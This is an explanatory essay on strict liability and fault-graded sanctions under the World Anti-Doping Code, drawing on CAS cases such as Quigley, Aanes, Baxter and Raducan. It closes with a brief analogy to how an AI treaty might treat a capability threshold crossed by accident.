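# Strict liability and fault-graded sanctions in the World Anti-Doping Code, and the choice they pose for an AI treaty

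## The rule, the people it binds and the terms it uses

The World Anti-Doping Code is the rulebook that sports organisations around the world use against doping. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes the Code and revises it about every six years. The first edition took effect in 2004, and the newest takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its best-known rule is strict liability. An athlete whose urine or blood contains a prohibited substance has committed a violation even if she did not mean to take it, did not know she had taken it and was not careless. What she knew and how careful she was matter later, when a panel decides how long to ban her.

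### One sample, three questions

Suppose a swimmer wins the 100-metre backstroke at the world championships in 2027 and gives a urine sample afterwards. The laboratory finds testosterone, an anabolic steroid, and determines that it came from outside her body. She says she never knowingly took it. Those handling her case must decide whether she committed a violation, whether she loses her result, and how long she has to stay out of sport.

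A panel can believe her explanation and still find that she committed a violation. Under Article 2.1 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, athletes have a personal duty to keep prohibited substances out of their bodies, and the drug's presence in her sample is enough to establish a violation unless she has a medical exemption for it. The organisation that brings the charge does not have to prove that she meant to dope, knew she had taken the drug, or was even negligent.

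She loses her backstroke title automatically. Under Article 9, an athlete in an individual sport who commits a violation in connection with a test at a competition loses the result of that competition, along with the medal, points and prizes, regardless of fault. The organisers may also cancel her results in other races at the same championships. If she proves that she bore no fault, they must let those results stand unless the violation probably affected them. She also loses whatever she wins between the day of the sample and the start of her suspension, "unless fairness requires otherwise".

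Her intent and fault count fully in deciding the ban. For a first violation with a substance like testosterone, the sanction can range from no ban to four years, or longer in aggravated cases. A swimmer who could prove that a rival had spiked her drink despite all her precautions might serve no ban, but she would still have committed a violation and would still lose the gold medal.

### Who does what

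WADA writes the rules and monitors the bodies that apply them. Its Foundation Board, which includes representatives of governments and the Olympic movement, approves changes to the Code by a two-thirds majority that must include a majority of the voting members from each group. WADA publishes the Prohibited List of banned substances and methods at least once a year and accredits the laboratories that analyse samples. It does not normally test athletes itself, but may do so in exceptional circumstances.

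Anti-doping organisations test athletes and prosecute doping cases. They include the international federations that govern each sport worldwide, national anti-doping agencies, and the organisers of major events, such as the International Olympic Committee. The international swimming federation would most likely bring the charge against the swimmer. It must notify her within 21 days of the laboratory's report. She will also face a provisional suspension, which keeps her out of competition until the case ends. WADA's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026) gives testosterone as an example of a substance that triggers one. If she respects the suspension, the time counts towards any ban.

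The laboratory reports what it found and takes no part in deciding the case. Unless the swimmer accepts the charge or gives up her right to a hearing, a first-instance panel decides the case. The panel may not include staff or board members of the prosecuting organisation, or anyone who worked on the investigation. From 2027, national sports governing bodies may not appoint the people who conduct hearings. WADA expects a decision within two months of the hearing.

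Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). An athlete below international level normally appeals to a national body first, and the case can then go to CAS. CAS hears the matter afresh and owes no deference to the first panel. The athlete, the prosecuting organisation, the international federation, the athlete's national agency and WADA can all appeal. The International Olympic Committee and the International Paralympic Committee can also appeal if the decision may affect their Games. The swimmer who finished second cannot appeal, although she stands to gain from the disqualification. WADA's right of appeal matters in practice because it lets WADA challenge a national panel that has been too lenient with an athlete from its own country.

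### How a private rulebook binds athletes and governments

The Code binds the swimmer through the rules of her sport, which she accepts as a condition of taking part, like the rules on false starts. It is not a statute or a treaty. The organisations that sign up to the Code (its signatories) must copy its central articles into their own rules without changing their substance. Those articles cover the list of violations, the rules of proof, the sanctions, most of the appeal rules and the definitions. WADA's comments beneath many articles come with them and guide their interpretation. Two athletes who test positive for the same substance in similar circumstances should therefore face the same rules, whatever their sport.

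Countries apply the Code in different ways. The United Kingdom does so through the UK Anti-Doping Rules, according to *The World Anti-Doping Code*, an introduction by its anti-doping agency, UKAD. Australia uses both legislation and a national policy that its sports adopt. Its national agency, Sport Integrity Australia, reports that Parliament passed a bill on 15 October 2026 to implement the 2027 Code, and that the bill received Royal Assent on 26 October.

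Most governments cannot be parties to a private document like the Code, so they support it by ratifying the International Convention against Doping in Sport, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in October 2005. Unlike the Code, the convention binds them. Article 22 of the Code only sets out what the sports movement expects of governments, such as letting testers cross borders, letting samples travel securely, sharing information, and respecting arbitration as the preferred way to resolve doping disputes. A country that has not ratified the convention may lose the chance to host major events, which puts some pressure on governments to meet these expectations.

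Sports bodies face more direct consequences. If a signatory fails to apply the Code properly and does not correct the problem, WADA can propose penalties ranging from a fine and loss of funding to the exclusion of a federation's sport from the Olympic Games. A signatory can dispute the penalties at CAS before they take effect.

### The terms

An adverse finding (the Code's "Adverse Analytical Finding") is a report from a WADA-accredited or WADA-approved laboratory that a sample contains a prohibited substance, a trace of its use, or evidence of a prohibited method. The trace may be a metabolite, which the body produces from the substance, or a marker, which is a compound or biological reading that points to use. Before treating the finding as a violation, the organisation in charge checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption and whether the testers or the laboratory departed from WADA's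 standards.

A prohibited substance is specified unless the Prohibited List identifies it as an exception, which makes it non-specified. Specified substances are those that an athlete is more likely to have taken for a reason other than improving performance. WADA mentions marijuana and the stimulants in some cold medicines, and warns against thinking of specified substances as less important or less dangerous. Testosterone and EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, are non-specified. The label affects the starting length of the swimmer's ban and who has to prove whether she acted intentionally, but not whether she committed a violation.

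Strict liability means that the prosecuting organisation can establish a violation without proving intent, fault, negligence or knowing use. UKAD tells athletes that they alone are responsible for any prohibited substance in their system, however it got there. The principle covers only two of the Code's eleven kinds of violation: the presence of a prohibited substance in a sample, and the use of a prohibited substance or method. Within the use violation, a charge of *attempted* use still requires proof of intent, and tampering with a test, which is a separate violation, also requires intentional conduct.

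"Intentional" has a special meaning in Article 10.2, which sets the starting length of the ban in cases like the swimmer's. An athlete acts intentionally if she knew that her conduct was a violation, or if she knew of a significant risk that it might be one and manifestly disregarded that risk. Someone who swallows an unlabelled pill from a training partner, knowing it could easily contain a steroid, may therefore count as an intentional doper even if she never wanted to take a steroid.

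Fault is a wider idea, meaning any breach of duty or any lack of care appropriate to the situation, and it comes in degrees. An athlete who takes a supplement without reading the label may not have intended to dope and still be considerably at fault. She serves no ban if she bears no fault at all, and the panel may shorten the ban if her fault was not significant.

Disqualification is the loss of a competition result with its medals, points and prizes. A ban (the Code's "period of Ineligibility") is the time during which an athlete may not take part in sport. During a ban, the swimmer may not compete in any sport that a signatory governs, coach athletes who are subject to the Code, or sit on a federation's board. She can still swim, and in one of WADA's examples a banned swimmer may use a separate lane in the pool where the national team is training, as long as she has no involvement in the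 team's session.

### Which edition applies

According to Sport Integrity Australia, WADA's Foundation Board approved the 2027 Code on 5 December 2025. Signatories must have it in their rules by 1 January 2027, and the 2021 edition applies until 31 December 2026.

The rules on violations and sanctions that apply to a case are generally those in force on the date of the violation. If the swimmer had given her sample in November 2026 and come before a panel in March 2027, the panel would start from the 2021 rules but follow the 2027 rules on procedure. Article 27.2 contains an exception for *lex mitior*, the milder law. The panel may give the athlete the benefit of a more lenient 2027 rule if it finds that the principle properly applies in the circumstances of the case.

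Article 27.3 allows athletes who are already serving a ban on 1 January 2027 to ask the organisation that handled their case to consider a reduction in light of the new Code. They must apply before the ban expires, and they can appeal against the decision. Panels and agencies will probably be working with both editions of the Code for some time.

### The same choice in an AI treaty

A treaty that limited what AI models can do would raise a problem similar to the swimmer's. Its drafters would need a capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability at which a rule attaches consequences. One example might be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Testers check whether a model has reached the threshold through a capability evaluation, in which they give it a set of tasks under controlled conditions and score its performance. The score depends partly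 on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that falls short in one evaluation may therefore reach the threshold in a later, more thorough one. Developers also cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a careful developer could cross the threshold by accident and might not find out until afterwards. Drafters of a treaty that forbids a level of capability therefore have to decide whether crossing it by accident is a breach. If the treaty does not specify this, one government can claim that the measurement alone proves a breach, another can reply that its developer took every reasonable precaution, and neither will be obviously wrong. As of October 2026, no treaty that forbids a level of AI capability is in force.

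## Why anti-doping law left intent out of the violation

Sports federations were punishing athletes without proof of intent well before WADA published its first Code. Courts and arbitrators accepted the practice with conditions. The most important condition, which the Code still follows, was that an athlete who was not at fault could lose a result but should not serve a ban.

### An English judge accepts a ban without proof of intent

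Sandra Gasser, a Swiss runner, finished third in the women's 1,500 metres at the 1987 World Championships in Rome and tested positive for steroids. The International Amateur Athletic Federation (IAAF) took away her medal and banned her for two years. It also voided her win in Brussels six days after the Rome race, which helped cost her $20,000 in prize money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Runner Gasser Tests Positive for Steroids and Is Heavily Penalized*.

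Gasser asked the High Court in London to overturn the ban. Her lawyers argued that independent tests had found her drug-free, the Los Angeles Times reported in June 1988. They also argued that the IAAF's rules were an unreasonable restraint of trade because they did not let an athlete shorten her ban by showing that she was morally innocent. Under that doctrine, English courts will not enforce a term that unreasonably stops someone from earning a living.

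Mr Justice Scott upheld the ban. His judgment was never formally reported, but Kaufmann-Kohler, Rigozzi and Malinverni (2003) quote the key passage in *Legal Opinion on the Conformity of Certain Provisions*. Gasser's counsel had argued that innocent people should not have to suffer so that the guilty do not escape. The judge replied that this was "not a submission which is invariably acceptable", because the criminal law also had absolute offences, which require no guilty mind, and mandatory sentences.

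The comparison is limited because the judge was deciding whether the IAAF's rule was reasonable enough to enforce, and a rule can pass that test without being the best one available. English courts continued to give federations this latitude. In 1996 the Court of Appeal refused to treat tennis's drug-testing procedures as an unreasonable restraint of trade, according to The Independent's *International Tennis Foundation's drug test rules upheld*.

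### The shooter and the cough syrup

Seven years after Gasser lost, a Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) panel defended strict liability at length but ruled for the athlete in *CAS 94/129 USA Shooting & Q. / Union Internationale de Tir (UIT)* (1995). Lawyers usually call the award Quigley, after the shooter.

Quigley was in second place after the first day of a World Cup skeet event in Cairo in April 1994. That night he had a fever and began to hallucinate. At about three in the morning his coach called the hotel doctor, who diagnosed bronchitis and a chest infection. The Americans showed the doctor a card listing banned and permitted drugs, and explained that Quigley would probably face a drug test the next day. The doctor assured them that the antibiotics and cough syrup he was prescribing were allowed, and signed a note listing them. The syrup contained ephedrine, a stimulant that the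 card listed among banned cold medicines. Quigley testified that the bottle had no label and that he could not read the box, which seemed to be in Arabic.

He took the syrup, won the gold medal and declared both medicines on his doping control form. The executive committee of the international shooting federation, UIT, was "convinced" that he had not meant to improve his performance. It still annulled his result and suspended him for three months, and the United States lost the Olympic qualifying place that came with the win.

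The panel agreed with UIT in principle. It accepted that strict liability could be unfair to someone who had relied on bad advice while ill in a foreign country, but compared this to getting food poisoning on the eve of a competition, which is also unfair and doesn't lead anyone to postpone the event. Excusing accidental use to spare one competitor would be deliberately unfair to all the others. The panel added that many intentional dopers would escape punishment if federations had to prove intent, and that the litigation could cripple federations with small budgets.

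UIT lost because of how it had written its rule. Article 2 of its regulations defined doping as the use of a listed substance "with the aim of attaining an increase in performance". UIT itself had found that Quigley had no such aim, so he had not doped under that definition. The federation pointed to a supplement to its regulations, which provided that inadvertent use of substances like ephedrine "shall be penalized". It also relied on the International Olympic Committee's (IOC's) rules and on its own consistent practice. The panel rejected these arguments because the supplement dealt with penalties only after an offence had been established, the regulations had not adopted the IOC's definition, and consistent practice could not replace a rule. It gave Quigley his medal back.

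The panel's concern with clear drafting went beyond UIT's mistake. An athlete who thinks that only intentional use counts can reasonably accept a doctor's syrup in the middle of the night after asking the right questions. If he knew that any trace would cost him his medal, he might decide to put up with the cough. The panel therefore saw the wording as a matter of legitimate expectations. In its view, rules that can affect careers had to be predictable and properly adopted by an authorised body, and athletes had to be able to understand them without knowing how a few insiders had applied them for years. The panel also wanted the testing procedures to be "crystal clear" under any strict liability rule. This makes sense, because the case then rests almost entirely on the laboratory result.

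Quigley's victory was narrow. The panel refused to award him costs, partly because he and his coaches should have known about the problem with cough syrups. It expected UIT to correct its regulations, after which the federation might validly punish another shooter for the same conduct. Other federations already had the wording they needed. Nine months later, in *CAS 95/142 L. / Fédération Internationale de Natation Amateur (FINA)* (1996), a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel found that swimming's medical rules did provide for strict liability and that this standard did not require intent.

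### Separating the result from the ban

Quigley left open whether a federation with a clear rule could ban someone who had done nothing wrong. Panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) disagreed about this. In *CAS 98/222 B. vs International Triathlon Union (ITU)*, a triathlete's case, the panel called strict liability "essential and indispensable" to an efficient fight against doping. A wrestler named Aanes raised the question again in *CAS 2001/A/317 A. / Fédération Internationale de Luttes Associées (FILA)* (2001).

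Aanes had finished fourth at the Sydney Olympics and tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. For five or six weeks before the Games, he had taken six tablets a day of Pyrovate 500, a supplement from his sponsor, a wholesaler of health products. A laboratory later found steroids not listed on the label in the product. The IOC disqualified him, and FILA, the wrestling federation, suspended him for two years.

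The wrestler did not contest the disqualification, and the panel saw nothing wrong with cancelling a result regardless of guilt, since all competitors must have equal chances. It treated the suspension differently because a ban stops a professional athlete from earning a living in his trade, damages his standing and leaves a stigma. The case fell under Swiss law, which protects these interests as part of a person's "right of personality". The panel weighed them against FILA's interest in catching dopers and held that the federation could not ban an athlete who had acted with neither intent nor negligence. It would have accepted a ban without fault only if there were no other meaningful way to fight doping.

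The panel thought the federation, FILA, could make the athlete prove his innocence. FILA still had to show, if he disputed it, that the officials had taken the sample properly, that it had been transported securely and that the laboratory had analysed it well. The panel would then presume that he was at fault, but he could rebut this, for example by proving that someone else had maliciously given him the drug.

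Aanes could not rebut it. The panel accepted that he had not known what was in the tablets. But he had heard at his training camp that a weightlifter had tested positive for nandrolone and that supplements were under suspicion. His trainers checked the labels of his products, and he kept taking them. The IOC had also publicly warned about mislabelled supplements in 1999 and 2000. The panel found him negligent and cut the ban to 15 months.

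It also declined to follow the earlier awards that had applied strict liability to suspensions, because it thought those panels had often relied on arguments that justified only disqualification, without asking what a suspension was for. They had considered the athlete's guilt anyway when they set the length of the ban.

### What the 2003 Code adopted

The Code made the same division. Sports bodies and governments endorsed it unanimously on 5 March 2003, according to WADA's *Play True* (2003). In the final draft, Articles 2.1 and 9 already worked much as they do today. The ban for a first violation was normally two years, which later editions changed. Under Article 10.5, an athlete who proved she bore no fault served no ban, and one who proved her fault was not significant could have her ban cut by up to half.

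Kaufmann-Kohler and her co-authors had delivered their legal opinion a week before the vote, concluding that this draft complied with human rights standards. They were not sure those standards applied, because courts generally treated human rights as protection against the state and most federations were private bodies. But they tested the Code against them in case the courts changed their approach. On the violation itself, they relied on *Salabiaku v France*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held in 1988 that a state may, under certain conditions, punish "a simple or objective fact" without proof of intent or negligence.

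Bans were harder to defend, because national courts disagreed. Swiss judges had declined to apply criminal-law principles to doping cases, and Mr Justice Scott had upheld a ban under rules that did not accept innocence as a defence. German courts required fault, and the Frankfurt appeal court had held that nobody could be barred from working, even temporarily, unless they were personally to blame. The Code had to work in all these countries, so Kaufmann-Kohler and colleagues assumed that a ban required fault and advised WADA to write that into the text. The result was Article 10.5. They also persuaded the drafters not to count a violation without fault as a first offence. This mattered because a second offence then normally meant a life ban.

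The opinion is therefore good evidence of why the Code was drafted as it was, but it is weaker as an independent endorsement. Rigozzi (2008) later confirmed that the three had prepared it on behalf of WADA, and they were assessing a text they had helped to improve.

### Intent is hard to prove from a sample

A urine sample can show that an athlete has a steroid in her body, but not whether she took it on purpose. Unlike public prosecutors, federations cannot compel witnesses to testify, and an athlete can say she doesn't know where the drug came from. Kaufmann-Kohler and colleagues worried that a coach or team doctor could take the blame. They also quote a United States appeals court, which found in the case of the runner Mary Decker Slaney that without an eyewitness or some presumption against the athlete, it would be "nearly impossible" to prove that anyone had taken testosterone.

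These are good reasons for making the athlete prove her innocence, but they don't justify treating her innocence as irrelevant. The Aanes panel dealt with the same difficulty by presuming fault and letting the athlete rebut it, and a federation could treat the violation in the same way. An athlete who proved that someone had spiked her drink would then have committed no violation. Strict liability also doesn't avoid costly arguments about what athletes knew and how careful they were, because the parties still have them when a panel sets the ban. It does let the organisers decide who gets the medals before those arguments are resolved.

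The argument has no force where the federation already accepts that the athlete is innocent. UIT had decided that point in Quigley's favour, so it did not have to prove anything about his state of mind and needed another reason for taking his medal away.

### An accidental benefit still disadvantages rivals

The other reason is fairness to the other competitors. If a drug helps an athlete win, it makes no difference to the runner-up whether the winner took it deliberately. Alain Baxter, a British skier, lost his slalom bronze from the 2002 Winter Olympics after taking a medicine that contained a banned stimulant. The CAS panel in his case, which Kaufmann-Kohler and colleagues quote, considered it irrelevant whether he should have read the label more carefully.

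Fairness to rivals justifies disqualification much better than it justifies a ban. Cancelling an athlete's result removes her unfair advantage from the competition. Keeping her out of races a year later does nothing more for the people she beat, and it protects future rivals only if the drug is still helping her. A ban needs another justification, such as punishment or deterrence, and both depend much more than fairness does on whether she did anything wrong.

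Even for disqualification, the argument weakens when the drug had no effect. Shayna Jack, an Australian swimmer, tested positive for what CommBar Matters' *Court of Arbitration for Sport dismisses WADA appeal* describes as a "pharmacologically irrelevant" quantity of a banned substance, which gave her no benefit. A rival could hardly complain of a disadvantage from that trace, although it was enough for a violation. (CAS left in place a decision that had taken two years off her four-year ban.)

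In 2003, Kaufmann-Kohler and colleagues thought it "somewhat precarious" to base automatic disqualification mainly on a probable or potential advantage, because athletes would start to argue that the drug had not helped them in that event. WADA's comment on Article 9 instead based disqualification on the principle that only a "clean" athlete should benefit from her results.

A fixed rule is easier to apply because panels don't have to work out how much a few sips of cough syrup helped a feverish shooter. UIT's medical advisers believed that ephedrine could improve shooting, while the Quigley panel said that cough medicine was not known to contain anything useful in the sport. But the fixed rule is about who is eligible to win, so a federation that adopts it should not tell every disqualified athlete that she gained an unfair advantage.

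### Strict rules may make athletes more careful

The Aanes panel pointed out that an athlete controls what he eats and drinks, which medicines he takes and who has access to his food. If he will lose his result whatever his excuse, he has a strong reason to be careful. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, an economic analysis of accident law, explains why strict liability can have different effects from a rule that punishes only carelessness, even though the two might seem to encourage equal care.

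Shavell considers drivers who may injure pedestrians, and first assumes that only the drivers can affect the risk. Under a negligence rule, a driver pays for an accident only if he failed to take due care, while under strict liability he pays for every accident he causes. Drivers take due care under both rules, because it is cheaper than paying for the accidents that carelessness would cause. But careful drivers still have some accidents, and under negligence the pedestrians bear those losses. A careful driver therefore has no reason to consider them when he decides how much to drive, and he may take trips that are worth little to him. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause.

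An athlete's supplements raise a similar problem. Suppose it costs her $20 to have a product tested. A tested product still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a positive result, and each accidental positive does $50,000 worth of harm to her rivals and her sport. The expected harm from taking the product is then $50, and its full cost, including the test, is $70. If the product is worth only $40 to her, people as a whole are better off if she doesn't take it. She will take it under a negligence rule, because she pays only for the test, but not if strict liability makes her pay for the harm as well. The figures are made up, but they show how strict liability can discourage athletes from taking unnecessary supplements, as well as encourage them to check the ones they take.

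Courts generally reserve strict liability for dangerous and uncommon activities, whereas taking vitamins is ordinary. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If he is right, the fact that most athletes take some kind of supplement is not an argument against strict liability.

Anti-doping law fits Shavell's 1980 model only loosely. Drivers in the model pay damages equal to the harm they cause, but the value of a lost medal has no fixed relation to the harm an athlete does to her rivals. Shavell also assumes that people are risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. An athlete who stands to lose the biggest result of her career may become too cautious and refuse medicine she needs. The Quigley panel imagined a shooter with a chest infection who might have "summoned the fortitude" to turn down a prescription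 from a stranger, but it is unclear whether sport gains much from such refusals.

The ban also works more like a negligence rule in which the athlete has to prove that she was careful. In practice it may still discourage her from taking supplements, because she cannot be sure of proving that she was careful and must show utmost caution to avoid a ban entirely.

Sometimes no precaution would have helped, as when a rival spikes a drink that the athlete has guarded carefully or a drug reaches her through an ordinary meal. A stricter rule cannot make her more careful in such cases. She could lower the risk only by eating out less or competing less, which few people would want.

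Shavell's model also includes only the people who cause accidents and the people who suffer them. In doping, supplement makers and doctors affect the risk as well, and the Code does not make a manufacturer pay for a mislabelled product. The Aanes panel hoped to put some pressure on manufacturers through their customers. It feared that if athletes could use a misleading label as an excuse, producers would have one more reason to keep mislabelling. That may be true, but refusing the excuse means holding an athlete responsible partly to influence a company she has little control over.

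### The athlete who cannot explain the result

Critics object that strict liability condemns innocent people. One commentator, quoted by Kaufmann-Kohler and colleagues, said it catches most of the guilty while "sacrificing a few 'innocent' ones", and thought this incompatible with the basic principles of a civilised society.

The usual reply is that a panel still considers innocence when it decides on the ban. This is a much better answer than Gasser received in 1988, and it works well for athletes like Quigley, who could name the syrup, produce the doctor's note and point to the syrup's other ingredients in his sample.

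The 2003 draft's rule for reducing bans works badly for an athlete who does not know how a banned substance entered her body. Jessica Foschi, an American swimmer, tested positive for a trace of the steroid mesterolone in August 1995. She, her parents and her coach denied knowing anything about it and took polygraph tests. Her father hired a private investigator to look for evidence of sabotage, but the investigation found nothing conclusive, according to Doping.nl's *CAS 1996_156 Jessica K. Foschi vs FINA*. Under the 2003 draft, she would have had to establish how the steroid entered her body before a panel could reduce her ban for little or no fault.

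Kaufmann-Kohler and colleagues admitted that the presumption of fault could do "some injustice" to innocent athletes in this position. They defended it because an athlete is better placed than her federation to find out where a drug came from, and because they considered it essential to an effective anti-doping policy. They also noted that she only had to show that her explanation was more likely than not. That lower standard helps an athlete who has an explanation, but an innocent athlete who cannot find the source may serve the same ban as someone who doped and kept quiet.

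## Deciding whether there is a violation

At this first stage, an athlete who has no idea how a steroid got into her body is in the same position as one who can explain it. The panel has to decide whether the steroid was in her sample, whether she had medical permission for it, and whether a mistake by the testers or the laboratory could have caused the result.

The organisation that brings the case must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". In the 2027 Code, WADA places this standard above a balance of probability but below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and compares it to the standard most countries apply in cases of professional misconduct. The organisation can usually meet this standard with the laboratory's report, because the panel presumes that an accredited laboratory analysed and stored the sample correctly.

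### From the sample to the violation

Article 2.1 gives athletes a personal duty to achieve a result. A swimmer who has every supplement tested and still ends up with testosterone in her urine has breached that duty.

Testers divide an athlete's urine between two bottles, A and B, and the laboratory analyses the A sample first. A positive A result is enough if she waives analysis of the B sample and nobody analyses it. Otherwise, the B sample has to confirm the finding. The organisation can order the B analysis even if she does not ask for it. A laboratory can also split either sample into two parts and use the second part to confirm the first, unless she waives that analysis.

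If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, the organisation may still be able to charge her with *use* of the drug under Article 2.2, provided it has reliable data from one sample and a satisfactory explanation for the lack of confirmation in the other. It can also prove use without any positive sample, through evidence such as a confession, witnesses, documents, or changes in her blood and urine readings over time.

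An athlete can commit a violation even if the Code did not bind her when she took the drug. Suppose the swimmer takes a steroid in March, joins her federation in April and gives a positive sample in May. Her federation cannot charge her with use, because the rules did not apply to her in March, but it can charge her with presence. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes this as a clarification. If the federation has evidence of the earlier use but no positive sample, it may still refuse her membership under its own eligibility rules.

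The rule is easier to understand as protection for an athlete's rivals, who have to race against her while the drug is in her body. That would explain why it holds her responsible even if she took the drug before she had a duty to avoid it. WADA treats substances that are prohibited only in competition similarly. An athlete may take one legally during the week and still commit a violation if it shows up in her sample on race day.

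### How much of the substance is enough

Any reported quantity of a prohibited substance is enough for a violation unless WADA has set a decision limit (a concentration the sample must exceed) or special criteria for reporting or evaluating that substance. In 2019, for example, WADA changed the Code to let laboratories report "atypical" findings for certain substances that the body also produces. These findings need further investigation before anyone brings a charge.

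The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) also sets minimum reporting levels for some substances and tells laboratories not to report estimated concentrations below them. According to its guide, these levels help to deal with known contaminants, such as growth promoters given to livestock in some countries and diuretics found in otherwise innocuous products. A minimum reporting level gives an athlete less protection than a decision limit. She cannot challenge the level WADA has chosen or, once the laboratory has reported her sample, argue in her defense that the true concentration might have been slightly lower.

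Alain Baxter, the British skier who lost his Olympic bronze, had taken a substance with no threshold. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Baxter / International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2002), he had long suffered from a blocked nose and used a Vicks inhaler at home, where it was on the list of permitted products. At the Salt Lake City Games, the team doctor recommended a different Vicks product, but it did not work well enough. Baxter then saw what looked like his usual inhaler in a shop in Park City and bought it without asking the doctor. The American version contained levmetamfetamine, but he did not read the back of the packet, where it was listed.

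Levmetamfetamine and the street drug known as "speed" are mirror-image forms of the methamphetamine molecule. The experts on both sides agreed that levmetamfetamine was only about 5–20% as potent a stimulant as speed. They thought it very unlikely to have had any stimulant effect at the level in Baxter's sample, roughly 20 to 25 billionths of a gram per millilitre.

Baxter argued that the IOC's list, which named methamphetamine, did not cover levmetamfetamine, the weaker form. The IOC had refused to run a test to tell the two forms apart, so the panel assumed in his favour that he had taken the weaker one. It then held that the list covered both forms and that any amount was a violation. The panel suggested that the IOC might distinguish between them or introduce a threshold, as it had for caffeine, but the panel had to apply the rules as they stood.

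An athlete could probably still make Baxter's argument about what the list covers, but she could not argue that a substance does not belong on it. Article 4.3.3 of the 2027 Code makes WADA's decision to prohibit a substance final, even if an athlete can show that it does not improve performance.

### What can defeat the charge

A medical exemption defeats the charge if the finding is consistent with what the exemption allows. An international-level athlete applies to her federation for an exemption, and can sometimes obtain one after the test. The organisation also checks whether she took the substance by a permitted route, because WADA allows some substances by certain routes.

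The other main defence is that the laboratory departed from WADA's standards in a way that could have caused the positive result. Suppose the swimmer shows that the laboratory probably broke a rule on storing samples, and that this could reasonably have caused the result. The organisation must then prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the breach did not cause it.

Similar rules apply to mistakes in collecting or handling the sample and to a failure to tell the athlete when the laboratory would open the B sample. For a failure to tell her, WADA suggests that the organisation could meet its burden by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular.

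Other mistakes give the athlete no defence, however serious they are. WADA may take action against her national agency if it mishandled her personal data or failed to educate her about doping, but this does not affect her violation. She also cannot defend against a positive result by arguing that testers had too little reason to wake her in the middle of the night.

She can also challenge the validity of the testing method. The panel presumes that a method is valid if WADA approved it after consulting scientists or if it has been through peer review. She must notify WADA before challenging a method, and WADA can then join the case. This makes it harder for a single athlete to overturn a method without WADA there to defend it, but she may also face a much better-funded opponent.

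From 2027, an agency that wants to drop an adverse finding for some other reason must first ask an independent expert for an opinion. The agency must notify the athlete and impose any mandatory suspension before it asks the expert. It can reject the expert's advice, but if it drops the case anyway and a violation is found on appeal, it must pay the appealing parties' costs. According to the World Anti-Doping Agency's guide, the new procedure follows recommendations by Eric Cottier, an independent prosecutor who examined a case involving Chinese swimmers.

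WADA intends the procedure for rare cases, such as when a group of athletes probably all took in the same contaminant and have a reasonable chance of proving they were not at fault. The Code allows an agency to leave undecided whether there was a violation if pursuing the case would be unconscionable, but even then it does not treat the athletes' innocence as a defence.

### A doctor's mistake is not a defence

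The Romanian gymnast Andreea Raducan made several sympathetic arguments for keeping her all-around gold medal from the Sydney Olympics, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected them all in *Andreea Raducan / International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2000). She was 16 and had gone to the team doctor with a headache and a runny nose. He gave her a Nurofen Cold and Flu tablet on 20 September 2000 and another during her warm-up the next day. The tablets contained pseudoephedrine, a stimulant. Her A sample contained about 90 micrograms per millilitre, more than three times the limit of 25 then in force, and the B sample confirmed the result.

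Raducan said she had trusted the doctor, who had looked after her for years, and had taken the tablets only to treat her cold. Her experts said the drug would have made her gymnastics worse. The panel replied that the IOC's rules required neither intent nor a competitive advantage for a violation. It also rejected an argument based on her weight of 37 kilograms. A heavier gymnast might have passed the test after taking the same dose, but the rules did not adjust the limit for body weight.

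Her age made no difference either. The 2027 Code treats some young athletes more leniently, but mainly when deciding on the ban. A 16-year-old who had competed in open international events would also not qualify as a "Protected Person" on the basis of age.

She also pointed out that the form completed at the doping control station recorded 62 millilitres of urine, below the required 75, while the laboratory had recorded 100. The panel found that the laboratory had received enough urine for a valid analysis and that the irregularity could not reasonably have affected the result. The current rules on laboratory mistakes would probably lead to the same conclusion, because the error she had shown could not have put pseudoephedrine in her sample.

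Raducan filed her appeal on the evening of 26 September, and the panel issued its award on 28 September, before the Games ended. The panel might have needed much longer if her medal had depended on what the doctor knew and what she, as a teenager, should have asked him.

Her case also shows that a finding of violation reveals little about the athlete. The IOC's director general said Raducan had taken the medicine in all innocence, according to myKhel's *Cold cure drug costs Raducan gold* (2000).

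### The other violations usually require more

The Code treats presence and use more strictly than most other violations. The table gives the mental element of each of the eleven violations, based on WADA's text and comments. New Zealand's rules contain the same eleven violations, set out in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 2*.

| Article | Violation | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
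| 2.1 | Presence of a prohibited substance in a sample | None |
| 2.2 | Use of a prohibited substance or method | None for use; intent for attempted use |
| 2.3 | Evading, refusing or failing to submit to a test | Intent for evading or refusing; intent or negligence for failing to submit |
| 2.4 | Three missed tests or failures to file location details in 12 months | Not stated in the article; a separate WADA standard defines the failures |
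| 2.5 | Tampering with the testing or disciplinary process | Intent |
| 2.6 | Possession of a prohibited substance or method | None stated for physical possession or exclusive control; otherwise knowledge and intent to control it |
| 2.7 | Trafficking | Intent |
| 2.8 | Administering a prohibited substance or method to an athlete | Intent |
| 2.9 | Complicity in someone else's violation | Intent |
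| 2.10 | Working with a banned coach, doctor or other support person | Knowledge of the person's disqualifying status |
| 2.11 | Threatening or retaliating against people who report doping | Intent |

Possession falls between the strict violations and those that require intent. If testers find steroids in an athlete's car, she has committed a violation unless she shows that someone else used the car. If she shows this, the anti-doping organisation has to prove that she knew about the steroids and intended to have control over them. She can also defend herself with an acceptable justification, such as carrying an adrenaline injector for emergencies.

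These differences can produce an uncomfortable result when a doctor makes a mistake. Administration requires intent, so a doctor who did not realise that a tablet contained a prohibited substance might not commit a violation, while the athlete who trusted him would. In Raducan's case, the IOC did punish the doctor, expelling him from the Sydney Games and banning him from the 2002 and 2004 Games, as myKhel reported.

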